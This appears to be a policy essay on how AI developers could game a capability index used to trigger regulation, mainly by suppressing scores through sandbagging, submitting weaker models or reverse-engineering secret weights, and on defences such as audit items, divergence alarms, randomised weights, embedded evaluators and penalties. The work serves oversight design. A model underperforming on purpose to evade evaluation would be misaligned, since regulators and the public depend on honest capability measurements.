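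A comparison measure that nobody has gamed can still be too infrequent or imprecise to support an accusation of gaming. NAEP takes place every two years at most, and reardon and colleagues put the reliability of its two-year changes at 0.38 since 2015, meaning that well over half of the variation between states in those changes was noise.

Koretz and Béguin suggest placing the comparison inside the high-stakes test. Some of its questions would be audit items, which cover neglected parts of the subject or present familiar material in an unfamiliar way. For Pythagoras's theorem, an audit item might allow a calculator and have an answer that isn't a whole number. Pupils who had learned only the two ratios would do worse on it than on the usual questions. Because everyone takes both kinds of question in one sitting, differences in motivation largely disappear.

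Koretz and colleagues tried this in three studies with New York's mathematics tests, where they already knew that scores were inflated. They checked whether the difference between scores on audit items and ordinary ones was larger for pupils who had scored just below the "proficient" mark the year before, because teachers have the most to gain from coaching those pupils. They couldn't interpret the raw difference, since the audit items might simply be harder. In many of the trials, the difference was larger for those pupils. In a number of others they found nothing, although the design made inflation hard to detect. In one study, for example, each version of the test had room for only four extra items.

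An AI regulator could also compare groups. Developers have the strongest reason to suppress scores when their models would otherwise score slightly above a trigger, so unusual gaps would be more suspicious among models with reported scores just below it than elsewhere on the scale. But there would be far fewer models than pupils, perhaps too few for the pattern to show.

Audit items would work differently for suppression. If a developer had trained a model to fail a recognisable kind of question, the model should do surprisingly well on audit items written in an unfamiliar style. If the developer had instead submitted an early version of the model, it would score low on both kinds of item, so the audit items would not expose the suppression.

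For capability scores, comparing the official score with one the developer wants to be high, such as its advertised score, could work even better than using a score the developer has no stake in. A developer near a trigger benefits legally from a low official score, so it can make the two scores match only by giving up some of that benefit or some sales. But the advertised score may be inflated, so a gap doesn't show which score is wrong. It still gives the regulator a reason to rerun both tests under the same conditions.

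### When the comparison starts to count

A comparison measure stays reliable partly because nothing depends on it, which is why the regulator chose it. But once a gap between that measure and the warning index can trigger an investigation, a developer has a reason to close the gap, and it can do so by changing either figure.

Even NAEP is open to doubts of this kind. Kentucky's NAEP reading score rose in 1998, and a dispute followed over whether leaving out pupils with disabilities had produced the gain. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar ones who had taken the state test and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. The episode shows how the choice of whom to test could move an audit score without anyone cheating. In this case, the researcher also had to use the high-stakes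 state test to check the low-stakes NAEP.

Car regulation may be heading the same way. Since 2021, new cars in the EU have had to carry a device that records their fuel use. In the Commission's first results, the gap for petrol and diesel cars was about 20 percent. These records are much more complete than drivers' notes, but they come from equipment that the manufacturer installs. A 2019 regulation required the Commission to study whether a manufacturer's real-world results should be used to adjust its official average from 2030. If they were used that way, manufacturers would have a direct interest in what the devices record.

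Developers have less incentive to game the alarm if a gap between scores leads only to closer inspection. A false alarm then takes up some of an honest developer's time, and a dishonest developer can't be sure that closing the gap is worth the trouble. An alarm that automatically triggered legal duties would invite much more gaming, and would also impose those duties on developers whose scores diverged because of honest changes in training.

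### Divergence tests in AI

Issues in Science and Technology proposes that oversight bodies constantly review whether AI tests still measure what they should. The warning signs it lists include a divergence between benchmark gains and real-world outcomes, sudden saturation of a benchmark, and shrinking differences between the leading systems. It also recommends using several measures that constrain one another instead of one total. Because this is a design proposal rather than a trial, it gives no figures for how much gaming such a system would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

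GSM1k and a comparison of advertised and unadvertised benchmarks by Ho and colleagues tested parts of this idea by using gaps between scores to look for inflation. Neither was designed to measure how reliably an alarm could identify a developer that was suppressing a score.

The UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging exercise comes closer to addressing that question, though it didn't test divergence alarms. In the first phase, the investigators caught the model that underperformed on one test and cleared the one that underperformed on many, as you would expect if a single low score stands out but general weakness doesn't. But they also suspected all the normal models, so catching the first model is only weak evidence.

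A proper trial would need many more models, some with one suppressed score, some with several and some with none. Researchers would fix the prediction and the alarm threshold before seeing the results, then count the correct and false alarms in each group. Some of the models with no suppressed scores would have to be trained by new methods, because an alarm that works only while training methods stay the same would be of little use for frontier AI.

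## Do undisclosed weights resist gaming better?

A regulator could keep the index's weights secret so that developers don't know which scores to change. This probably does make gaming harder for a while. But developers can work out fixed weights from published results, and a developer that lowers its score on every component doesn't need to know the weights.

### Four things a regulator can hide

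Secrecy can cover the weights, the components, the test questions or the threshold, and each leaves a developer ignorant of something different.

| Hidden | What the developer can't tell | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Which component moves the index most | Change all the components together |
| Components | Which abilities the regulator tests | Submit a model that is weaker at everything |
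| Test questions | The exact tasks | Make the model better or worse at the whole skill |
| Threshold | How low a score has to be | Leave a wide margin |

A regulator can hide one part of an index and publish the rest. School exams usually work this way, since pupils know the syllabus and how much each paper counts, but not the questions.

Hiding the threshold is the most direct defence against scores piling up just below it. In the earlier example, crossing a threshold of 65 cost a developer $50 million and lowering a score cost $10 million per point, so suppression was worthwhile for models up to 5 points above the threshold. Suppose instead that developers know only that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 70. Within that range, each point of suppression reduces the chance of crossing by 10 percentage points, which saves an expected $5 million but costs $10 million,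 so suppression is no longer worthwhile for any model.

Hiding the threshold works only if the range of possible thresholds is wide enough. If customers never see the official score and suppressing it costs $2 million per point, that range has to be more than 25 points wide. A law that vague would leave many developers unsure whether it applied to them. The threshold also wouldn't stay secret, because once the regulator announces that a model scoring 66 is covered and one scoring 64 isn't, everyone knows roughly where it is.

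### How fixed weights leak

Weights leak even faster if the regulator publishes both the component scores and the totals. Take an index with three components and secret weights a, b and c that add up to 1. One model scores 80, 60 and 40 on the components and 66 overall. Another scores 60, 80 and 50, and 64 overall. Anyone can then write

80a + 60b + 40c = 66

60a + 80b + 50c = 64

a + b + c = 1

The only solution is a = 0.5, b = 0.3 and c = 0.2, so two published results are enough to work out all the weights. Rounding the totals to whole numbers hardly hides the weights, since it leaves each one uncertain by at most 0.025. Working out the weights of a ten-component index would take results from nine sufficiently different models, but these could come from nine different companies, because every developer can use every published result.

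If the regulator withheld the component scores, developers could estimate them by running similar tests themselves. Their estimates of the weights would then be rougher, but under the cost-per-weight rule, a developer only needs to know which component lowers the index most cheaply.

Publishing only whether a model crossed the trigger reveals much less about the weights. Suppose an index has two components, the trigger is 65, and a model scores 80 on one and 50 on the other. If the regulator says the model is covered, the first component's weight must be at least 0.5. That halves the range of possible weights, and five results this informative would narrow it to a width of about 0.03. Most results would reveal less. A model that scores 90 and 85 is covered whatever the weights are, so its result reveals nothing about them. With only a few frontier models a year, secret weights might last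 several years under this rule, though outsiders would also learn much less about AI progress from the index.

Even if the weights are perfectly secret, a developer can still lower every component. Because the weights add up to 1, taking 3 points off each component takes exactly 3 points off the index. In the earlier example this cost $18 million, compared with $10 million for a developer that knew the weights and could concentrate on component B. Secrecy therefore makes gaming up to 80 percent more expensive, but gaming still costs much less than the legal duties if those cost $50 million.

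A divergence alarm also pushes developers towards lowering everything equally, so combining the two defences would add less protection than it might seem.

### When hiding the rule helps

The economist Edward Lazear used an analogy with speeding drivers to study when a tester should announce what is on a test. Suppose the police can watch only 2 miles of a 10-mile road, and the fine is $100 for each watched mile on which a driver speeds. If they keep the location secret, speeding on any one mile brings an expected fine of $20. A driver who values speeding at $15 a mile will obey the limit on the whole road, while one who values it at $30 will speed on all of it. If the police announce the location, both drivers will obey on the 2 watched miles and speed on the other 8, so the first driver will speed more than under secrecy and the second will speed less.

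Secrecy therefore works on people who can be deterred by a small chance of a penalty. Lazear (2006) concluded in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* that testers should tell pupils who find learning hard exactly what the test will cover. An AI regulator with enough staff to audit only two of ten components thoroughly would face the same choice. If developers could save $50 million by gaming a component and the fine were $100 million, a one-in-five chance of an audit would not deter them, because the expected fine would be only $20 million. The regulator would do better to announce which two components it will audit and get honest scores on those.

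*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) analyses a problem closer to hidden weights. It extends Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model to an employee who has two tasks and, unlike the employer, knows which is easier. If the pay rates are public, the employee concentrates too much on the easier task. The employer can instead announce two pay schedules, one favouring each task, and toss a coin to choose between them after the work is done.

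Suppose one schedule weights the tasks 0.8 and 0.2, and the other reverses the weights. An employee who achieves 50 on both tasks scores 50 either way. One who achieves 100 on one task and nothing on the other scores 80 or 20, depending on which schedule the coin selects. The average is also 50, but a cautious employee will prefer the certain 50 from balanced work.

Ederer and colleagues trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they couldn't predict what the examiners would ask. Bevan and Hood, who documented the gaming of ambulance targets, likewise recommended more randomness in how the government assessed health services.

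Ederer and colleagues cite the *U.S. News* ranking of American law schools as an example of an index with public weights. It gave 40 percent to reputation, 25 percent to selectivity, 20 percent to graduates' success in finding work and 15 percent to resources. Some schools cut their full-time intake to raise their students' median test score, or created make-work jobs for their own graduates. In 2010 *U.S. News* signalled that it would no longer fully disclose its method.

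Random weights also have a cost, because the employee has to be paid for bearing the extra risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that some public scheme is better than a hidden one if any of three conditions fails:

- The employee knows something the employer doesn't about which task is easier.
- The employee dislikes risk enough to work on both tasks.
- The employer gains enough from having both tasks done, rather than one done very well.

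AI developers easily meet the first condition, since they know much better than a regulator how hard it is to change each score. Whether they dislike risk enough is less clear. A large company can absorb an unexpected safety review, while a small one might not survive a long delay.

The last condition depends on what the index measures. If it measures bad behaviour, the regulator wants developers to spread their effort across every kind of misconduct. If it measures capability and developers are trying to suppress it, the regulator gains nothing if they suppress all the components evenly. Hidden weights then help only by making suppression harder. The theory therefore supports hidden weights more strongly for a measure like Gray Swan's cheating rate than for a capability index.

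### Reacting less to the score

A regulator can also weaken the incentive to game an index without hiding anything. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, recommend committing in advance to respond less strongly to a score that people can manipulate.

In their model, each person has a true level η and a gaming ability γ. The decision-maker sees only a score x and responds to it at a rate β. People push their scores up more when the response is stronger:

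x = η + mβγ

Here m measures how easy the score is to manipulate. If the decision-maker ignored the score, nobody would game it, and the best estimate of η would be x, which suggests setting β at 1. But once people know the score counts, they game it and it becomes less informative. The decision-maker could keep lowering β until it matched the quality of the data. In Frankel and Kartik's illustration, β settles at 0.7.

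They show that the decision-maker should lower β further, perhaps to 0.6. Going slightly below 0.7 wastes a little information, but near that point the reduction in gaming improves the data by more than enough to compensate. If gaming ability is unrelated to the true level and varies just enough to produce the figure of 0.7, the average squared error is 87 percent of the variance in η at a β of 1, 30 percent at 0.7 and 27 percent at 0.6. Most of the benefit therefore comes from lowering β from 1 to 0.7.

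That last step is hard to maintain because the scores look cleaner at 0.6, and a fresh analysis of the data would suggest a rate of about 0.76. A regulator who adopted that rate would bring the gaming back.

For an AI index, this lesson favours legal duties that increase gradually with the score rather than in a single large jump. If the cost of those duties grew by $5 million for each point between 60 and 70, developers would have the same average incentive as under a secret threshold in that range, and each would know what duties it faced. Frankel and Kartik also assume that people differ in how well they can game a measure. If every developer lowered its score by exactly 5 points, a regulator who knew this could add 5 back.

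### When secrecy makes decisions worse

Hiding a rule can also hurt the people who wrote it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the error rate when people have to guess a rule minus the error rate when they know it. A positive price means that publishing the rule would reduce errors.

A bank might want to lend only to applicants with honest credit scores of at least 600. If it knows that applicants can raise their scores by up to 50 points to get a loan, it can set the cutoff at 650. If the cutoff is public, everyone with an honest score of 600 or more reaches it and nobody else does, as the bank intended. If the cutoff is secret and applicants believe it is 640, those with honest scores between 600 and 640 raise them only to 640, and those between 640 and 650 leave theirs unchanged. Because of this 10-point mistake,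 the bank rejects everyone in both groups, even though it wanted to lend to them.

The price of opacity can also be negative, so secrecy doesn't always hurt. But in experiments with loan data, Ghalme and colleagues found that secrecy could disproportionately harm applicants with few social connections, who had less information to guess the rule from.

Ghalme and colleagues say the problem arises because the rule-maker no longer knows how people will respond. The same applies to undisclosed weights. If the weights are public, a regulator who knows roughly how hard each component is to game can work out which one developers will target and guard it. If the weights are secret, developers act on guesses that the regulator can't see, so the regulator has a harder time telling which component to guard.

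Secrecy also gives people a reason to investigate. In Germany, volunteers donated their credit records to a project that tried to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring company. AI developers have more money than those volunteers and are much better at fitting models to data.

### Bank stress tests

The closest real case of a secret formula with legal force is the stress test that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, introduced after the 2008 financial crisis. Each year the Fed uses statistical models to estimate how much money each large bank would lose in a severe recession. The results help set how much capital the bank must hold to absorb losses. Like an AI developer near a trigger, a bank can save a lot of money by getting a better result.

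The Fed used to keep the details of its stress-test models secret. Daniel Tarullo, then one of its governors, explained in 2016 that "full disclosure would permit firms to game the system". A bank that knew the models could move its risks into whatever they measured badly, and so pass the test without becoming safer. Until 2018 the Fed published only a broad description, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). From 2019 it released more about certain equations and showed how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios, but it didn't fully reveal the models.

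*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) examines whether regulators should keep their stress test models secret. In the paper's model, a bank chooses between a safe investment and a risky one. The bank knows how the risky investment would perform in a crisis, while the regulator has only a noisy estimate. If the regulator reveals a favourable estimate in advance, the bank makes the risky investment even when it knows the estimate is wrong. If the estimate stays secret, the bank has to worry about failing the test.

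Suppose the risky investment earns the bank $10 million if the bank passes the test and costs it $30 million otherwise. The bank will then invest only if its chance of passing is above 75 percent. Secrecy thus deters a bad investment with a 20 percent chance of passing, as intended, but it also deters a good one with a 70 percent chance, and society loses a useful loan. The regulator can fix this by making the test easier. If that raises the chances to 80 percent for the good investment and 35 percent for the bad one, the bank makes only the good one.

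Leitner and Williams found that a secret test beats a fully public one if the regulator can adjust its difficulty freely. Partial disclosure can be better still, for example when banks have a strong appetite for risk. But an earlier version of the paper, Leitner and Williams (2020), showed that full disclosure beats secrecy if banks differ enough and must all meet the same standard. For example, a second bank might stand to earn $60 million if it passes and lose only $20 million if it fails. It would invest whenever its chance of passing was above 25 percent, so the easier test would let it make the bad investment. The original, harder test would stop it, but would again deter the first bank from making the good investment.

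AI developers also differ widely in size, products and appetite for risk, so a single secret standard could suit some of them badly. The equivalent of the lost loan would be a useful model that a cautious company doesn't build or release because it can't tell whether the law would apply.

Banks had long complained that even careful preparation could end in an unexpected and expensive failure. In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would make the tests more transparent, citing changes in administrative law (*Due to evolving legal landscape & changes in the framework*, 2024). Industry groups sued that month for more openness and a say in the rules. In October 2025 the Fed asked for public comment on the models themselves (Federal Reserve, 2025). It also proposed to invite comment on the recession scenarios every year and on any material change to the models (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025).

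In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) left banks' existing stress-test requirements in place until 2027 so that it could use public comments to revise the models. On September 30 it voted six to one to adopt the final rules, which largely follow the 2025 proposals, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. From 2028 the Fed will also average each bank's results over two years. It expects the reforms to make capital requirements about half as volatile without materially changing their overall level.

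Michael Barr, the only Federal Reserve governor to vote against the stress test reforms, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and make banks less resilient, according to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report by 鲍 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official, argued that the test is increasingly hollow and that the Fed should stop using it to set capital requirements. He said the Fed should instead use stress tests more flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

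The Fed changed course under legal pressure, so the episode doesn't show that secrecy had failed to prevent gaming. It is also too early to know whether banks will exploit the published models. The episode does suggest that a secret formula with legal force may be hard to defend in the United States, even for a powerful regulator with a plausible reason for keeping it secret. An AI agency would be newer and would probably face lawsuits from companies with as much money as the banks.

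### Held-out AI tests

AI evaluators mostly hide questions rather than weights. Hiding questions has worked fairly well against score inflation, since developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. For example, the unpublished GSM1k problems exposed inflated arithmetic scores.

A held-out test protects a score only if the developer has no access to the questions. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians and kept mostly unpublished. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this. Epoch AI admitted it should have been more open. It said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and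 that Epoch AI was keeping some of them from OpenAI as a check.

The public version of o3 solved only about 10 percent of the problems when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. That isn't good evidence of cheating, because the public version was a different model from the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI had probably used more computation, and the set of problems had changed.

A later comparison of scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier was more informative. It was possible only because Epoch AI had withheld 20 of the tier's 48 problems from OpenAI, which had access to the other 28. In early 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 10 of the 20 withheld problems and 5 of the 28 others. If OpenAI had trained the model on the problems it could see, the model should have done better on those. The samples are small and the two groups may not have been equally hard, but the results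 give no sign that access had inflated the score.

Questions can also leak through ordinary testing, because an evaluator who tests a model on its developer's servers has to send the questions there. The organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles calls one of its question sets "semi-private" for this reason. A regulator could instead run the model on computers that the developer can't monitor, though companies would worry about someone stealing the model.

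Hidden questions protect much less against suppression. A developer that trains its model to do badly at biology doesn't need to know which biology questions the regulator will ask, and an early version of a model will score low on any set of questions. Hiding the questions mainly prevents a developer from making its model fail those particular questions while answering everything else normally.

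### Objections to secret rules

The legal objection to the Fed's secrecy would also apply to an AI index. People generally expect to be able to find out what a law requires before it penalises them, and California's officials already have to consider this when they review the state's AI law. Secret weights would leave any developer near the trigger unsure whether the law covered it.

By analogy with an American court case about school tests, a regulator could probably defend hidden questions on published subjects more easily than hidden subjects or a hidden threshold. *Teaching to the test* describes the case, *Debra P. v. Turlington*, in which ten Black students sued Florida's school superintendent after failing the state's graduation test three times. A study then found a wide disparity between what schools taught and what the test covered, and a federal court barred the state from using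 the test to deny diplomas for at least four years. The students complained that they hadn't had a fair chance to learn the material, not that the state had kept the questions secret.

Secrecy also makes appeals harder. A developer that scores 66 against a trigger of 65 can't check the arithmetic, nor can outsiders, and the developer can't show that a faulty test made the difference. The economist Paul Kupiec argued in *A regulatory stress test to-do list* that confidentiality hinders independent checks of how well bank stress test models perform.

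Officials could also abuse secret weights. In the first section's example, Model A scored 70, 60 and 40 on the three components, and Model B scored 62, 40 and 90. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, Model A reaches the trigger of 65 and Model B gets about 60. With weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, Model B gets about 69 and Model A gets 56. An official who chose the weights after seeing the scores could decide which company the law applied to, and nobody outside could tell. The World Bank's managers did something similar with China's Doing Business score, even though the index's method was public.

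Undisclosed weights can favour some companies without any abuse, because some will know more about the weights than others. A developer with many models in the index has more results from which to work out the weights, and one that hires a former official may learn them directly. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes research showing that when people can learn about a hidden rule only from others like themselves, differences in what they know lead to unfair decisions. Publishing every result would reduce these differences among developers, but it would also let them work out the weights.

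### Random draws and late disclosure

A regulator could answer several of these objections by publishing the whole method and drawing the weights at random after developers have submitted their models. Until the draw, there would be no secret to leak, sell or pass to a favoured company. This is essentially the coin toss that Ederer and colleagues studied.

Suppose a model scores 80 on all three components of an index, the trigger is 70, and lowering any component by one point costs the developer $1 million. If the weights are public and the first component's is 0.5, the developer can lower the index to 70 by taking 20 points off that component, for $20 million. If a lottery will decide which components get the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the cheapest way to be sure of reaching 70 is to take 10 points off each, for $30 million. If avoiding the trigger is worth $50 million, suppressing scores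 is worthwhile for models up to 25 points above the trigger when the weights are public, but only up to about 17 points above it under the lottery.

The lottery would treat some honest developers arbitrarily. A model with scores of 80, 70 and 60 would get a total between 67 and 73 depending on the draw, and cross a trigger of 70 in three of the six possible cases. Using one draw for all the models submitted in a round would at least hold them to the same standard. It would still be odd to give biology a weight of 0.2 by chance if the regulator thought biology was the greatest danger. Drawing each weight from a narrow range around its intended value would reduce this problem but also make the weights easier to guess.

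The alternative is to choose the weights deliberately, keep them secret during a round of testing and publish them afterwards. The regulator would give a sealed copy to a court or an independent auditor before the round began, so nobody could change the weights after seeing the scores. Once the weights were public, developers could check their results and researchers could repeat the calculation.

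With either method, the regulator has to receive the models before it reveals the weights. A developer can't tailor a model that it has already handed over, just as a bank can't rearrange its loans for a recession scenario that the Fed publishes after the date on which it examines them. But a company could still submit a weaker model than the one it uses itself, so the regulator would have to check that the two were the same.

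Late disclosure also shows developers what the regulator cares about. If the weights stay similar from year to year, developers can use last year's to predict this year's. If they change a lot, a rise in the index may reflect the new weights rather than better models, and the regulator would have to rescore old models to tell the difference.

Appeals would remain a problem because AI models go out of date quickly. A developer that discovered a mistake a year later might already have delayed a release and lost most of the model's commercial value. A reviewer with confidential access to the weights could hear urgent appeals during the round, though each additional person who knows the weights might leak them.

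## What else makes gaming harder or less worthwhile?

A developer deciding whether to suppress a score weighs what it would gain against the effort and the risk of being caught. A regulator can make suppression harder or less worthwhile, whatever warning signal it chooses, by placing evaluators inside the companies, punishing false statements, raising legal duties gradually and keeping the tests up to date.

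Let S be the amount a developer saves by staying below the trigger, c the cost of suppressing the score, P the penalty for getting caught and q the chance of getting caught. A developer that gets caught has to carry out the duties anyway and pay the penalty on top, so suppression is worthwhile only if

(1 − q)S − c − qP > 0

Suppose suppressing a warning index saves a developer $50 million (S) and costs it $10 million (c). With no penalty for being caught, suppression is worthwhile until the chance of discovery reaches 80 percent. Evaluators and whistleblowers raise that chance, the law sets the penalty, and lighter regulatory duties reduce how much a developer can save by avoiding them.

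### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only this version misses risks from models that companies have already been using internally. Apollo tests AI models and hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The argument also applies to suppressed scores, because a tester who sees only one version can't tell whether the developer's staff use a better one.

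An evaluator with access to a developer's internal models and training records can run the official test on the strongest version, since the records should show which versions exist and what training each received. The developer could then lower its score only by deceiving the evaluator, which is risky, or by weakening the model its own researchers depend on, which would hinder their work.

Several proposals rely on such access. Kaplan wants independent evaluators to check capability scores for unreleased models. The AI Futures Project wants outsiders to test internal models too, and Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that third-party auditors verify how each company uses its computing power. Under California's SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies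 verify their claims. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) concludes that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment to put the law into practice.

Developers already give outside evaluators substantial access voluntarily. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. Anthropic has also given METR employee-like access since October, works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to partner with outside auditors or evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes making embedded evaluators part of federal law. Until such a law passes, a company can withdraw the access it has granted.

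Giving an evaluator access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had been made, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. This would be a smaller problem for an index, because an evaluator could confirm that a company had submitted its strongest model without revealing how the company trained it.

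Evaluators' independence is harder to secure. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the companies they assess and accept no payment that depends on their findings. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the forum's longer standard for overlooking evaluators' recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also can't remove the incentive to be lenient for evaluators who hope to be invited back.

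METR's record is some evidence against that worry. In May, METR (2026) said publicly that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and five months later Anthropic gave METR deeper access. But METR is unusually prominent, and a company might find it easier to drop a lesser-known critic. A regulator could remove the pressure by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on all developers.

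In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection, that talk of auditing is premature. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify, and nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes starting with specific safety claims from developers, which evaluators would verify or falsify. Cotra's objection is weaker for a suppressed score, because an evaluator doesn't need a mature science of AI risk to check a company's records and see whether it submitted its strongest model.

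The evidence that giving auditors access to a model would expose suppressed capabilities is still indirect. Most of it comes from the laboratory studies in which auditors trained a model and brought out abilities they had failed to detect by questioning it. METR has not published an assessment designed to catch a developer lowering a capability score.

### Penalties, whistleblowers and audits

California's SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers must also be truthful about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

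The law would cover some suppressed scores. If a company cited a biology score of 64 as evidence that its model was safe, while its own staff were getting 72, the statement would probably be misleading. A low score for general capability is harder to fit under the law because it isn't a direct claim about a catastrophe. A developer that tested its model half-heartedly could also argue that it acted reasonably and in good faith, which the law accepts as a defence.

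New York's RAISE Act also penalises false statements, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Lawmakers modelled it closely on California's law, so its reach would be similar. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who compared a company's tests with its published framework could find a suppressed score, provided the framework committed the company to testing its strongest model thoroughly. A framework that promised only "appropriate testing" would give the auditor little to check.

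None of the three laws uses a capability index, so none requires developers to report one accurately. A law that used one would have to specify which version of a model a company must submit, and require the company to disclose the test conditions and any better results it had obtained.

The penalties are also small, with California's capped at $1 million per violation. With the same $50 million saving and $10 million cost as before, the chance of discovery needed to make suppression unprofitable depends on the penalty as follows.

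| Penalty | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| $1 million | 78% |
| $100 million | 27% |
| $600 million | 6% |

The last row shows roughly the fine that a company with annual revenue of $20 billion could face in the European Union. Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover for providers of general-purpose models, including those that supply misleading information in response to a formal request. A state fine could still hurt a company's reputation, and fines for several violations could add up, but state law alone would hardly make gaming less worthwhile.

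Dean and Larsen suggest a way to make gaming riskier for companies without a new law. They want companies to publish their compute figures in their SB 53 frameworks at first, and later in documents that carry real liability, such as their financial disclosures. They expect that executives and directors who might be liable for a false figure would start checking it themselves. The same approach could work for capability scores.

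Large penalties do little to deter a company that expects nobody to look. When Volkswagen rigged its diesel cars, American law already allowed fines of tens of thousands of dollars per car. Whistleblowers can help because suppression usually takes several people. If 20 employees know and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 33 percent. With a $100 million penalty, that would be enough to deter the developer in the example. If each employee's chance were 1 percent, the combined chance would fall to about 18 percent, which would not be enough.

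SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel. An engineer who prepared a weaker version for the regulator might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal, and New York's labour law offers similar protection. But these general laws may not help an employee who reports a suppressed score if suppressing it isn't clearly illegal.

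Heavy penalties also discourage disclosure. Test scores are noisy, and a company that could face a ruinous fine for an honest mistake will publish as little as it can. A law could limit this by punishing concealment more severely than error and letting companies correct a score without penalty if they report the problem first.

### Duties that rise in steps

A regulator can spread the duties over several thresholds, so that a developer who gets below one of them avoids only part of the cost. Suppose the law adds $10 million of duties at each of 61, 63, 65, 67 and 69, instead of imposing all $50 million at a score of 65. If lowering a score costs $10 million per point, no developer gains by lowering its score by more than one point, compared with up to five under the single threshold.

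This protection depends on suppression being expensive. If suppression costs $2 million per point, a developer could still profit by taking up to 25 points off its score to get below the lowest step. Models scoring up to 86 could then gain from suppression, nearly as high as the limit of 90 under the single threshold. Steps deter suppression only if lowering a score by a point costs more than the duties rise per point, which is about $5 million on average here. They therefore work best alongside evaluator access, which makes suppression more expensive.

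Gaming is also less worthwhile if the duties cost companies less. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes that when AI research by AI systems crosses a risk threshold, policy should encourage companies to shift resources to other goals, such as serving customers and developing new applications. A company would then recover some of the money it gave up by complying. If redirected computing power earned back half of the $50 million, suppression at $10 million per point would be worthwhile only for models up to 2.5 points above a single threshold, instead of 5.

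SB 53 already allows for steps in a limited way, since developers may define several tiers of thresholds in their own frameworks. No one has tested whether steps reduce the suppression of AI scores, so the case for them rests mostly on arithmetic. Steps also have drawbacks. In the example, models scoring between 61 and 65 would face duties they avoid under the single threshold, and the regulator would have five thresholds to monitor.

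### Judgement near the line

Another option is to let people decide the close cases. A law could impose no duties below a score of 60, full duties above 70, and a review in between. A panel would consider the score alongside other tests, the company's records and the evaluators' findings, so a developer would gain little by lowering its score from 66 to 64.

The edges of the range would still matter, but less. If a review costs $3 million and the panel imposes the $50 million of duties on a fifth of the models just above 60, crossing 60 costs a developer $13 million on average. Since suppression costs $10 million per point, it is worthwhile only for models up to 1.3 points above 60. If the panel imposes the duties on four fifths of the models just below 70, crossing 70 adds another $7 million on average.

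Judgement can also reward things that a score can't capture. Lifland and colleagues point out that if regulation followed estimates of actual risk, companies would have a reason to coordinate on safer algorithms even if those were ten times less efficient. Under a capability threshold, a safer model and a riskier one with the same score would face the same duties.

Giving a panel discretion makes regulation less predictable. Suppose a planned model would earn $40 million without the duties and lose $10 million with them, and its developer expects it to score about 65. Under a fixed threshold of 70, the company would build it. If the panel is equally likely to impose the duties or not, the model is still worth $12 million on average after the cost of the review, but a company that couldn't survive a loss might abandon it. Larger companies can absorb that risk and hire people to argue their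 case, so discretion tends to favour them.

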